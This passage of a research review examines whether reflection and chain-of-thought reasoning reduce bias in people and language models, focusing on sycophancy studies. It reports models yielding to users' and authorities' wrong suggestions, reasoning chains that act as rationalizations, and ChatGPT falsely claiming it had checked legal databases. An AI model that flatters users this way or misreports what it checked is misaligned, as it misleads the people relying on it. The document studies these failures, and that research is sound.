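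Reflection did change people's judgments of these cases. Only 39 per cent of those in the reflection condition rated their two scenarios alike, compared with 54 per cent of the others. But the order of the scenarios affected their judgments about as much as it did without reflection. It is impossible to say whether reflection improved their judgments, because these questions have no agreed right answers.

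About 62 per cent of the philosophers said they were familiar with framing effects, and 13 per cent claimed expertise in them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found no sign that these groups were less affected, though they had less statistical power for these comparisons.

Participants in the control condition were also free to take their time, so the experiment compares more thought with less. The psychologist David Mandel has also questioned whether the framing effect is irrational. People may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "600 people will die" to mean that at least 600 will die, which would make the gamble more attractive under the second wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the effect should then have been just as strong in the second scenario each person saw, which used the opposite wording, but choices there were closer to an even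 split. People may have wanted to be consistent with their first answer, but seeing the other wording did change their choices, while being told to imagine it had no detectable effect.

Another result suggests that some philosophers adjusted their principles to fit their reactions. Of those who had judged the trapdoor case, 32 per cent said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way was morally better than doing so less personally, compared with 22 per cent of those who had judged the pushing case. Non-philosophers showed no detectable difference. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found that the order of scenarios affected philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. They did not replicate this in 2015, so the evidence that skilled thinkers build principles around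 a biased judgment is mixed.

### The argumentative theory of reasoning

Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, propose that people often defend their first answer because reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade each other and to help listeners avoid being misled. A speaker needs arguments for her own side, so they expect people to be biased toward that side when producing arguments, a tendency often called myside bias. They expect people to be more objective when evaluating others' arguments, because a listener who wants to be well informed needs to tell good arguments from bad ones.

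Their best-known evidence comes from the Wason selection task. A person sees four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and knows that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. She must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, the cards the rule mentions, and then use reasoning to justify this choice. Only about 10 per cent of people working alone solve the task, but in one set of experiments about 80 per cent did so in groups. Transcripts show that most participants changed their minds only after others thoroughly convinced them.

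People can also do well alone if they want the rule to be false. In one experiment, the rule was an unflattering stereotype about a group. More than half of the participants who belonged to that group solved the task, compared with fewer than 20 per cent in the other conditions. Most people evidently can look for counterexamples but do not do so when they accept the conclusion.

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested the theory by tricking people into evaluating their own arguments. In the second experiment, 174 people gave quick answers to five logic problems. They then saw the problems again, wrote an argument for each answer and could change their answers. On the problem the researchers would later manipulate, only 23 people changed their answers and 141 did not. People were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one.

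In the last phase, participants saw each problem with an answer and argument that supposedly came from someone else. For one problem, the argument was their own, and the researchers presented a different answer as theirs. Among those who did not notice the trick, 58 per cent rejected their own argument. They rejected 69 per cent of the arguments for wrong answers and 43 per cent of those for right ones, so they could now tell the two apart to some degree.

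Nearly half of the participants said they had noticed the trick, and those who had answered correctly were more likely to notice, so the people who remained were not typical of the group. Some may also have rejected an argument just because they thought they had given another answer, but that cannot explain why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

Mercier and Sperber also review evidence that longer thought can strengthen a bias. In a 1975 study, people's attitudes became more extreme the longer they thought about something. Researchers have found this hardening most easily among people who know the most about politics, because they can think of more objections to arguments they dislike. These findings do not depend on the claim about evolution, which is difficult to test directly. Mercier and Sperber accept that reasoning sometimes corrects mistaken intuitions.

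### Reflecting with other people

Ambardekar uses the same findings to answer Kornblith's second argument. Even if people rarely correct themselves when they reflect alone, they also reflect together by asking each other what the evidence supports. Other people raise objections that a person would not look for herself, and she finds these harder to ignore.

Ambardekar gives the example of a three-question test that includes this problem: if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long would 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is 5. According to one report, 83 per cent of people working alone get at least one question wrong, while nobody does in groups of three or more. Ambardekar thinks that reflection also works better in groups with varied points of view and in institutions such as peer review.

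He claims only that Kornblith has not shown social reflection to be unreliable. People sometimes become more entrenched when they meet opposing arguments on politics and other emotive subjects. Mercier and Sperber add that discussion tends to strengthen the opinions of a group that already agrees. Asch's conformity experiments show that other people can also cause the bias. Social reflection seems most useful when people disagree and can recognise a good argument.

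### What this view predicts for language models

If reflection mostly confirms existing beliefs, a cue should affect a model's answers about as much after reasoning as before. In the notation used earlier, *d*(*L*), the probability that reasoning removes the bias, stays near zero however long the reasoning, so that

*B*(*L*) ≈ *b*.

In the earlier example, the cue would still shift answers by about 20 percentage points after a long chain-of-thought, rather than 8. The case for the biased answer would also become more detailed and persuasive, so readers might be more likely to accept it than if the model had given the answer alone.

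This could happen even if every step in the chain looked reasonable. A cue can shape the reasoning without appearing in it, like the unconscious influences on Kornblith's doctor, and the chain would then be a rationalization.

Researchers could also adapt the experiment by Trouche and colleagues by showing a model its own argument as if it came from someone else. If the model shares people's selective laziness, it should reject more of its bad arguments when they are attributed to someone else than when they are presented as its own. Conversation with a user is a less reliable remedy, because the user's opinion may itself be the cue that biases the model.

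The human findings may not carry over to models. Models did not evolve to win arguments, and reasoning models are trained to reach correct answers, which may teach them to find their own mistakes. The order of events also differs. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers explained their choice of stockings after making it, and Trouche and colleagues' participants wrote their arguments after answering. A model usually writes its chain-of-thought before it answers, so it has an answer to defend only if the cue has in effect settled that answer before the reasoning begins.

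## The view that reflection helps only when it comes before the answer

A third view is that reflection helps only when it comes before the answer. Nagel (2024), in *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning*, tested Kornblith's theory on chatbots. She found that GPT-4 solved a problem and explained its answer well when it reasoned first, and did both badly when it had to answer first. Nagel thinks reflecting on an answer afterwards can still be useful, because a person who spells out her reasons gives other people a chance to find her mistake. But her account suggests that reflection usually comes too late to help a thinker working alone who already has an answer to defend.

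### Two senses of reflection

One of the two activities Nagel calls "reflection" is working through relevant beliefs on the way to an answer. For example, a model asked how many apples a cafeteria has left may first write that 23 − 20 = 3, and then that 3 + 6 = 9. Nagel counts this as reflection only in a loose sense, because the model has not yet formed a belief about the answer and is attending to other beliefs that bear on it.

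The other activity begins after a thinker has reached a conclusion, when someone, perhaps the thinker herself, asks why she believes it. Nagel illustrates how badly this can go with the example of Steven Schwartz, a lawyer who filed a brief in a New York court citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When Schwartz asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked and that the case was in legal databases, although it had no access to those databases.

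Kornblith mainly criticises this defence of existing beliefs, which is also closer to reflection in the strict sense. He could therefore accept that working through a problem before answering improves the answer, and call this ordinary reasoning rather than reflection. But his example of the doctor whose biases affect a careful diagnosis suggests that he would not expect such reasoning to be free of bias.

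### Early results in arithmetic

Nagel's evidence that working through a problem helps comes from the first studies of chain-of-thought, in 2022, which tested Google's PaLM model on word problems for children aged about 9 to 12. PaLM solved 17.9 per cent of the problems when the prompt contained sample problems with only the answers, and 58.1 per cent when the sample answers included the working. When the prompt contained no samples, adding "Let's think step by step" raised PaLM's score from 12.5 to 43.0 per cent.

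In a published example, a model shown only bare answers gave 50 as the number of apples the cafeteria had left. Nagel suspects that it copied a pattern in which the answer is one more than the sum of the numbers in the problem. The numbers in the sample problem add up to 10 and its answer was 11, while those in the apple problem add up to 49. If she is right, writing out the steps removed the influence of an irrelevant feature of the prompt, but this is a guess about one example.

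The scores are now out of date. Shen and Yao (2026) report in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* that Qwen3-4B, a small model, solves about 97 per cent of a set of much harder mathematics problems when it reasons first.

### The pizza problem

Nagel wrote a new problem for GPT-4. Six basketball teams, each with 15 players, a coach and a timekeeper, are coming to lunch, along with three referees and five organisers. Players eat three slices of pizza each and everyone else eats two. If a pizza has eight slices, how many pizzas are needed?

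GPT-4 worked in steps without being told to:

- There are 6 × 15 = 90 players, who eat 270 slices.
- The other 20 people eat 40 slices.
- The total is 310 slices, or 38.75 pizzas, which rounds up to 39.

Nagel then asked how it had arrived at 39, and it went through the same steps in more detail.

She also gave GPT-4 the problem with an instruction to answer in one short sentence, and it answered 61. When she asked how it had got 61, it counted the coaches and timekeepers as players and reached 322 slices, or 41 pizzas. It wrote that there had been a mistake, but its correction repeated the same calculation. It then wrongly stated that it had allowed each player only one slice, added 23 pizzas for the missing slices, and ended at 64.

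GPT-4 had reached 41, two pizzas away from the right answer, before the extra 23 brought it back close to its first answer of 61. This fits Nagel's suggestion that the first answer spoiled the reasoning that followed. But this is a single example from an old model, and the two conversations differed in more than whether the answer or the reasoning came first. In one, GPT-4 had to explain a correct answer, and in the other a wrong one that Nagel's question repeated. A proper test would put a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer before the reasoning, and repeat each version many times.

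Nagel also cautions that GPT-4's successful explanation was accurate only in that it reported steps GPT-4 had written down, and only if those steps had helped it reach 39. The explanation did not describe the computations inside the network that produced GPT-4's text.

### Why the order could matter

Nagel points out that a calculation done in stages consists of very predictable steps, such as 20 × 2 = 40, and that by the end hardly any other answer is a plausible continuation. She says that sound steps make the right answer "inexorable". A model that has to answer at once has no such steps, and once it has answered, it may be more likely to defend that answer than to retract it.

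In the notation used earlier, a model that reasons before answering draws its chain from P(*z* | *x*). If it has already given an answer *y*₀, it draws the chain from P(*z* | *x*, *y*₀), so that answer can influence every step.

This effect is hard to isolate in ordinary models, which write from left to right. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) used diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and can fill them in any order. They gave three models 640 arithmetic questions with four options each, and reserved a blank for the answer after the space for reasoning. Without intervention, the models filled in the answer very early. The researchers then blocked the answer until about halfway through. For comparison, they blocked a single word or symbol in the reasoning that the model would have filled in equally early. Delaying the answer gave higher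 accuracy than delaying that word or symbol, by 2.5 and 2.2 percentage points in two related models and by 13.9 in a third.

Order made less difference when models had to judge whether a factual claim was true. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), Qwen3-8B was right 89.5 per cent of the time when it gave its verdict first and 88.0 per cent when it gave its justification first. Two other models did about 3 percentage points better with the justification first. One of these, a diffusion model, settled on a verdict within the first few steps whichever order the prompt asked for. A model may therefore have in effect decided on its answer before it produces its reasoning, even when the reasoning appears first in the text.

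*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) uses a trick question to show how little reasoning may achieve once a model has committed to an answer. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 85 to 100 per cent of sampled runs, depending on its instructions, and long reasoning hardly helped. In one chain, it considered that the car might already be near the car wash but never settled whether it was. The model made this error without anyone suggesting the wrong answer, though the result covers only one question and one small model.

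Reasoning models also tend to reach an answer partway through the chain and then keep checking it. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined this checking in eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Over 90 per cent of the checks left the answer unchanged, and mostly fewer than 2 per cent corrected a wrong answer. Checking took up 17 to 48 per cent of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Many of the first answers were correct, so even perfect checking would have confirmed most of them. Still, nearly all of the models' accuracy came from the reasoning before the first answer.

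### Parallels in people

Nagel compares step-by-step prompting to training that helps people resist a hasty answer. In a well-known problem, people read a description of Linda that fits the stereotype of a feminist. Many judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Sylvain Moutier and Olivier Houdé reported in 2003 that a 20-minute tutorial on the relevant rules did not improve people's answers to such problems, but that a tutorial on resisting the first answer, which warned them not to fall into the trap of thinking the problem easy, helped a great deal. Nagel concludes that people already knew the rules and needed to hold back long enough to use them.

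However, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022) later found, in *Debiasing System 1*, that short training in the logic of such problems improved people's answers, including their quick first ones. The training may work by improving intuition rather than holding it back.

Nagel's other parallel is accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself. She cites a research review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), for the claim that people generally answer more accurately if they know, before making a decision, that they will have to justify it. Philip Tetlock was more restrictive in a 2017 interview with Government Executive, saying that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. For accountability to help, he said, people need to expect questions from an audience they respect but whose views they do not know, and they must not feel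 obliged to defend what they have already said or done. Tetlock and Mellers write in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* that accountability can even make people more easily distracted by information that has little bearing on the question.

The condition about the audience's views matters for sycophancy. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment. Some expected to justify their opinions to another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, described as conservative or did not describe. Half wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies, and half afterwards. Those who expected an audience knew about it from the start.

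In the table, complexity measures how far a person's written thoughts recognised and connected different sides of an issue. The complexity and attitude scales both run from 1 to 7, and a higher attitude score means a more liberal attitude.

| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, ratings first | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, ratings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
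| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

When people did not know their audience's views, those who thought before giving their ratings wrote more complex thoughts than anyone else. People who had already given their ratings wrote simpler, more one-sided thoughts if they expected to defend those ratings. Both results support Nagel's view.

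The attitude scores do not support this view. People who thought first moved towards the audience's views when they knew them, while people who rated the policies first showed no detectable shift. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that the shift came largely from the thinking itself, as people tried to see the issue from the other person's side. They had expected people to adopt a known audience's views more or less automatically. The questions had no agreed right answers, so the shift was not necessarily a mistake, but it is the opposite of what one would hope to see if reflection is to protect against social pressure.

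### Where reasoning should help most and least

Nagel's account implies that reasoning should reduce a bias most on questions whose steps the model can check, though she does not apply it to situational biases. Suppose that a model is equally likely to give the right answer and a particular wrong one, and that a cue multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by four. The cue raises the chance of the wrong answer from 50 to 80 per cent. If the model first works through steps that favour the right answer by 99 to 1, the cue raises that chance only from 1 to about 4 per cent, a shift of 3 points instead of 30. If the steps favour the right answer by only 2 to 1, the cue still raises it from 33 to 67 per cent.

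This calculation assumes that the cue does not affect the reasoning steps. That is plausible in arithmetic, where 20 × 2 is 40 whatever the user thinks, but in a moral dilemma or a rough estimate, a cue can also change which considerations the model writes down.

Shen and Yao's results fit this prediction loosely. They had Qwen3-8B answer questions immediately and then solve them with a full chain-of-thought. When its immediate answer was wrong, the model repeated that answer after reasoning 26 per cent of the time on a broad academic test, but 62 per cent of the time on questions about events in a story. However, the story questions have fewer options, so a model that errs twice is more likely to give the same wrong answer by chance.

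The evidence from people is mixed. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment* (2011), people judged better when they had to justify how they reached a judgment than when they had to answer for its result, but only on tasks where the right answer was a simple weighted sum of the clues. A later study, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, found no gain in accuracy on either kind of task.

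On this view, reasoning should also help least when the cue is in the prompt before the reasoning starts, because the model then writes every step with the cue in its input. A cue should have less effect when it arrives after a reasoned answer than after an immediate one, because the model's input then also contains the steps that led to the answer. Anchoring and framing experiments normally put the cue in the question, so reasoning should help there only if the steps are strong enough to outweigh the cue. In the disease problem described earlier, a model can calculate that both programmes save 200 people on average, but that does not settle which one to choose.

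### Whether a user's opinion works like an answer already given

When a user writes "I think the answer is B", the model sees an answer before it reasons, much as GPT-4 had already given its answer of 61 before explaining it. If a model shifts towards an answer simply because it is in the input, it should not matter whose answer it is. Shen and Yao similarly assume that seeing a candidate answer shifts a model towards it, whether or not the answer is right. Their method for combining several models therefore has each model solve the question without seeing the others' answers.

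There is also reason to expect models to treat a user's text differently from their own, because chat systems mark which is which and training can teach models to use that distinction. Nagel notes that training on people's ratings can make chatbots tell users what they want to hear, so a model could agree with a user's opinion for reasons unrelated to consistency.

In the 1989 experiment, people who had already taken a stand defended it and did not detectably shift towards the audience's views. If models behave similarly, having already answered could make a model less likely to give in to a user who later disagrees, whether its answer was right or wrong.

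An experimenter could separate the two influences by presenting the same wrong answer as the user's opinion, as the model's own earlier answer or as an unattributed note, with reasoning on and off. If all three versions swayed the model about equally, that would suggest that any answer in the input has this effect. If the user's version swayed it more, that would point to deference, and comparing the runs with and without reasoning would show whether thinking first weakens the deference or, as with Tetlock's participants, strengthens it.

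## Whether reasoning makes models yield less to users and authorities

Reasoning first should make a model less likely to give in to a mistaken suggestion if reflection steadies judgment, but should make little difference if reflection mostly confirms what the model already believes. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) put about 6,000 questions to six language models, varying whether they suggested an answer and whether the model used chain-of-thought reasoning. Reasoning made the models yield less in most comparisons, but it made Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models tested, yield more.

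### A suggestion in the question

About half of the questions have a right answer. They come from tests of mathematics, academic knowledge and common misconceptions. One asks what colour an aeroplane's black box is (orange). The rest have no agreed answer. Some are everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague who uses company resources for a private project. Others ask the model to assess an argument or come from a survey of social attitudes.

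Each model first answered without a suggestion. The researchers then chose an option that the model had not picked and that was wrong if the question had a right answer. In one version of the prompt, the user wrote "I think the answer is" followed by this option, and added that they were curious what the model thought. In another, a Stanford professor suggested that the option was "possibly true". The researchers told the model either to answer with no other text or to think step by step first.

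The sycophancy rate is the share of questions on which the model gives the suggested answer after the suggestion is made. Feng and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable token, so random sampling should not have affected the results.

The table shows how often the model yielded on questions it had at first answered correctly, so each time it yielded, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

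| Model | User, direct answer | User, reasoning first | Professor, direct answer | Professor, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

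Averaged over the six models, reasoning cut the rate from 50 to 24 per cent when the suggestion came from a professor, and from 26 to 15 per cent when it came from the user. By the earlier formula, it removed about three quarters of the professor's influence on Qwen-2.5-7B. This is hard to reconcile with the view that reflection has no effect on bias. Even after reasoning, though, Qwen-2.5-7B still gave up a fifth of its right answers because a professor thought another answer was possible.

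Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, yielded more often when it reasoned. Its rate rose by about 9 points under both kinds of pressure. On questions it had first got wrong, the rise was about 20 points, from 25 to 45 per cent with a user and from 37 to 57 per cent with a professor. According to the paper's summary, reasoning generally reduces sycophancy, but the summary omits this exception. Claude 3.5 Sonnet yielded relatively rarely when it answered directly, so reasoning had less room to help, but that does not explain the increase. The earlier formula cannot describe this case because it assumes that reasoning creates no new bias.

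Of the six models, only o3-mini is a reasoning model, and it reasons privately even when the prompt asks only for an answer. The comparison for o3-mini is therefore between private reasoning alone and private reasoning followed by written steps.

Models mostly yielded more on questions they had first answered wrongly. Feng and colleagues suggest that the models were less confident of those answers. They also conclude that reasoning protects right answers more than wrong ones, as one would expect if it works by confirming the model's answer when it is right. Their figures only partly support this conclusion. When the user made the suggestion, reasoning lowered the rate of yielding by more percentage points on questions first answered wrongly, for all five of the models it helped. GPT-3.5's rate, for example, fell from 61 to 27 per cent on those questions but only from 32 to 24 per cent on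 the others. When the suggestion came from a professor, the rate fell more on questions first answered correctly for three of the five models.

A model can also become less sycophantic without its answers becoming more stable. With a suggestion in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B switched to a third option, neither its original answer nor the suggested one, on 4 to 5 per cent of questions when answering directly and on 31 to 37 per cent when reasoning. Feng and colleagues take these shifts as a sign of independent thinking. Some may be, since reasoning can lead a model to correct a wrong first answer, but others may just be new mistakes.

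### Questions without a right answer

All six models yielded more on the questions that have no agreed answer. Feng and colleagues counted how often each model yielded both with and without reasoning, in only one of those conditions, or in neither. The shares below are calculated from those counts, which leave out some of the questions (as many as half for Gemma-2-9B).

| Model | User, direct answer | User, reasoning first | Professor, direct answer | Professor, reasoning first |
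|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 41.5% | 20.2% | 91.5% | 46.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.0% | 38.4% | 64.6% | 30.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.4% | 45.9% | 89.2% | 54.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.3% | 20.6% | 64.0% | 31.2% |
| o3-mini | 27.0% | 13.2% | 82.4% | 70.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.4% | 22.4% | 40.5% | 41.9% |

Reasoning again made most models much less likely to follow a professor's opinion. When the opinion came from a user, two models yielded less after reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed, and GPT-3.5, Gemma-2-9B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet yielded more. In Tetlock's 1989 experiment, people who thought first similarly moved towards the known views of their audience. The mixed results for users' opinions also fit the prediction that reasoning helps most where a model can check its steps.

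Part of the rise may come from how the experiment defines yielding. Many of these questions offer only two options, so the suggested option was the one the model had not chosen at first. The paper's stated baseline is the model's direct answer without a suggestion. If the researchers also compared the reasoned answers with that baseline, any dilemma on which reasoning alone changed the model's answer would count as yielding to the user. This could account for some of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise from 1 to 22 per cent. It is a less likely explanation for questions with a right answer, because reasoning alone would have had to lead the model from that answer to the particular wrong one the researchers had picked.

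### Pressure after the model has answered

In the experiments above, the suggestion came with the question. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026), the user objected after the model had answered. "Agentic scaffolding" refers to the rounds of feedback and revision that are common when models work as agents. Six models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was truthful or deceptive; half came from real guests and half were invented. People do only slightly better than chance at this task, and the models were right on 52 to 74 per cent of the reviews. The user then told the model that it was wrong and that the opposite was true, whichever answer it had given.

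Jittham paired a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one from each of three companies: o3 with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3. The main measure was truth-bias, the share of reviews that a model calls truthful. After the user objected, truth-bias rose by 11.3 points for the reasoning models and 11.0 for the others. Jittham concludes from this that reasoning does not protect against sycophantic drift.

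Truth-bias is an odd measure of yielding, however, because a rise means only that models abandoned the answer "deceptive" more often than the answer "truthful". A model that called 90 per cent of the reviews truthful and then changed every answer would end up calling 10 per cent truthful, so its truth-bias would fall steeply. How often the models changed their answers is more informative. The reasoning models did so on 24 per cent of the reviews and the others on 27 per cent. They gave up a right answer on 17.3 and 21.5 per cent of the reviews respectively, a difference that Jittham found could be due to chance. In two of the pairs the reasoning model changed its answer less often, but o3 changed its answer on 24.5 per cent of the reviews and GPT-4.1 on only 15.5 per cent.

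The study is weak evidence about reasoning, partly because some of its figures are inconsistent. On average, the models switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 19 per cent of the reviews and from wrong to right on 6 per cent. That should have lowered their accuracy by about 13 points, but the paper reports a fall of 6.3. GPT-4.1 at first called only 15 reviews deceptive and then changed 31 of its answers, so at least 16 of the changes must have been from "truthful" to "deceptive". Its truth-bias should therefore have fallen, but it rose. The paper also states that reasoning was switched on only for o3 and R1, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without it.

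Two of its other conditions involved no opposing opinion. In one, the models were asked "Are you sure?" and changed 4 to 11 per cent of their answers. In the other, a model listed three reasons for its judgment and three against it, and then judged again. Average accuracy fell from 60.4 to 56.9 per cent. If these figures are sound, reflecting on an answer already given made the models slightly less accurate, much as one would expect from Nagel's account.

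Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested more recent models, all of which reason before they answer. The questions were about images: clock faces, pathology slides, mathematical figures and photographs chosen to test for racial stereotypes. The researchers kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly without pressure, then pressed a wrong answer on it in five ways, from a bare statement to appeals to authority or other people's opinions. The pressure came either with the question or in a second message, when the model could see its earlier reasoning and answer. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer, averaged over the five kinds of pressure.

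| Model | Pressure with the question | Pressure after the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.9% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.0% | 23.6% |

These rates are high for reasoning models that had just shown they could answer the questions. Stronger pressure did not have more effect. When the pressure came with the question, a bare statement of the wrong answer succeeded 58 per cent of the time on average, while an expression of confidence in it succeeded 24 per cent of the time. The models may have treated a bare statement as information supplied with the question, but an insistent user's claim as something to check. When the researchers reworded the messages, the bare statement remained the most effective, but the order of the less effective kinds of pressure was less certain.

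Islam and colleagues also checked whether models that wrote longer chains yielded less, and found no consistent relationship. The correlation was weak, positive for some models and negative for others. This does not support the prediction that a cue has less effect as reasoning gets longer, but it is not a strong test because the researchers did not vary the amount of reasoning on the same question.

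### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they compare different things. Feng and colleagues compared each model with itself, with and without written reasoning. Jittham compared different models, which differ in training as well as in reasoning. Islam and colleagues tested models only with reasoning, so their results show that reasoning models can yield a great deal, but not whether they would yield more without it.

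The timing of the pressure does not explain the differences in any simple way. On Nagel's account, a suggestion should have less effect once a model has worked out an answer and can see the steps. Grok 4.2 yielded less than a third as often when the pressure came after its answer, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash yielded more often. A second message made yielding more common on the pathology questions and less common on the other three kinds. So it is not generally true that longer conversations make models more sycophantic, though all of these conversations were short.

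The task seems to matter more. The pathology questions ask for a yes or no about what a slide shows, and the hotel reviews call for a judgment about a stranger's honesty. A model cannot settle either kind of question by writing out steps, and if someone tells it that "yes" is wrong, only one other answer is left. Islam and colleagues add that reasoning can gradually lead a model away from a fine visual judgment. Many of Feng and colleagues' questions, by contrast, are math problems that a model can solve again from the beginning.

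Reasoning can affect models differently even when the task and timing are the same. It had opposite effects on Qwen-2.5-7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered the same kinds of questions under the same instructions, so testing only one of them would have been misleading.

### When yielding is reasonable

Feng et al. and Islam et al. count any move to the suggested answer as sycophancy, while Jittham counts only moves from a right answer to a wrong one. But a suggestion from an informed person is evidence, and its weight should depend on how reliable the person is and how sure the model already was.

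Suppose that a model gives option A a probability of 0.7 and options B, C and D a probability of 0.1 each, and that a source then names B. Let *r* be the probability that the source is right, and suppose that when it is wrong it is equally likely to name any of the three wrong options. By Bayes' theorem,

P(B | source names B) = 0.1*r* / (0.1*r* + 0.9(1 − *r*)/3).

If the source is right 80 per cent of the time, the probability of B rises to 0.57 and that of A falls to 0.33, so the model should switch. If the source is right 40 per cent of the time, the probability of B rises only to 0.18 and A stays well ahead at 0.64. A and B are equally likely when *r* is 0.7, the same as the model's original confidence in A. In general, the model should switch when the source is more likely to be right than the model is, provided that the model's remaining doubt is spread evenly over the other options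 and that the model and the source make their mistakes independently.

Several of the results look like reasonable deference by this standard. A model should yield more on questions where it is unsure, and the models mostly yielded more on those they had got wrong. It should also yield more to an expert than to an unknown user, and all the models Feng and colleagues tested except Llama-3.1-8B did so throughout. A small model that has to answer an academic question immediately may well be less reliable than a Stanford professor. But the prompt did not give the professor's field, and "possibly true" is a weak endorsement. The users in Jittham's study deserved little deference, since people can barely tell real reviews from invented ones. For example, a model that is 60 per cent sure should keep its answer if the user is right only 55 per cent of the time.

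The calculation also offers a simple explanation of why reasoning helps. Suppose that reasoning raises the model's confidence in A from 0.7 to 0.95. When the source that is right 80 per cent of the time disagrees, that confidence falls only to 0.80, so the model should keep its answer. The model has obtained better evidence, like Grimm's woman who telephones her bank, and this doesn't require reflection in the strict sense.

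On questions with a right answer, both Feng and colleagues and Islam and colleagues always suggested a wrong one, but a model that sees a single question cannot know that the suggestions are always wrong. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time would gain 10 points of accuracy by always following a source that is right 80 per cent of the time, yet it would have a sycophancy rate of 100 per cent in an experiment where the source is always wrong. A fairer experiment would mix right and wrong suggestions, tell the model how reliable each source is, and check whether it yields more to reliable sources than to unreliable ones.

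Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate deference to evidence from deference to the user. They asked models how likely an outcome was, such as a negotiation ending a certain way or people in a given country finding an action acceptable. In one version no one gave an opinion, in another a named third party believed the outcome would occur, and in the last the user believed it. If the user is no better informed than the third party, moving further towards the user's view than towards the third party's is sycophancy.

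The researchers measured shifts in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A shift of 0.40 takes a probability from 50 to about 60 per cent. GPT-4o-mini moved by 0.32 when a third person held the belief and by only a further 0.08 when the user held it. About four fifths of what would count as sycophancy in an ordinary test was therefore a response to anyone's opinion. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 0.08 and then by another 0.07. The smallest Llama model barely reacted to a third person but moved by 1.16 for the user, enough to take a probability from 50 to 76 per cent. The size of these shifts depends on how the models are asked for probabilities. When the researchers sampled each probability five times, the total shift for the smallest Llama model fell by more than half.

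The third-person version is an imperfect control. Atwell and colleagues point out that a user who mentions only one person's opinion may seem to share it. A user can also know more than a stranger, particularly about their own circumstances, in which case it is reasonable to give the user's opinion some extra weight.

Atwell and colleagues also tested whether the models' probabilities were consistent. They used each model's own estimates of how likely an outcome was, and how likely a piece of evidence would be with and without that outcome, to calculate the probability the model should give the outcome after seeing the evidence. When the user agreed with the evidence, models that had already moved too far generally moved even further from this figure, while models that had moved too little came closer to it, but only by accident. The calculation leaves out the evidence that the user's opinion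 itself provides, so it cannot show how far a model ought to defer. The study also did not compare answers with and without reasoning. Repeating its three versions with reasoning on and off would show whether reasoning removes only the excess deference or the reasonable part as well.

### How far the results apply to newer models

Most of this evidence concerns old models. The newest of the six models Feng and colleagues tested, o3-mini, came out in January 2025, and those Jittham tested date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the company's current leading model on 9 November 2026, nearly two years after o3-mini. Islam and colleagues tested much more recent models, but several are smaller, cheaper versions rather than their developers' strongest systems.

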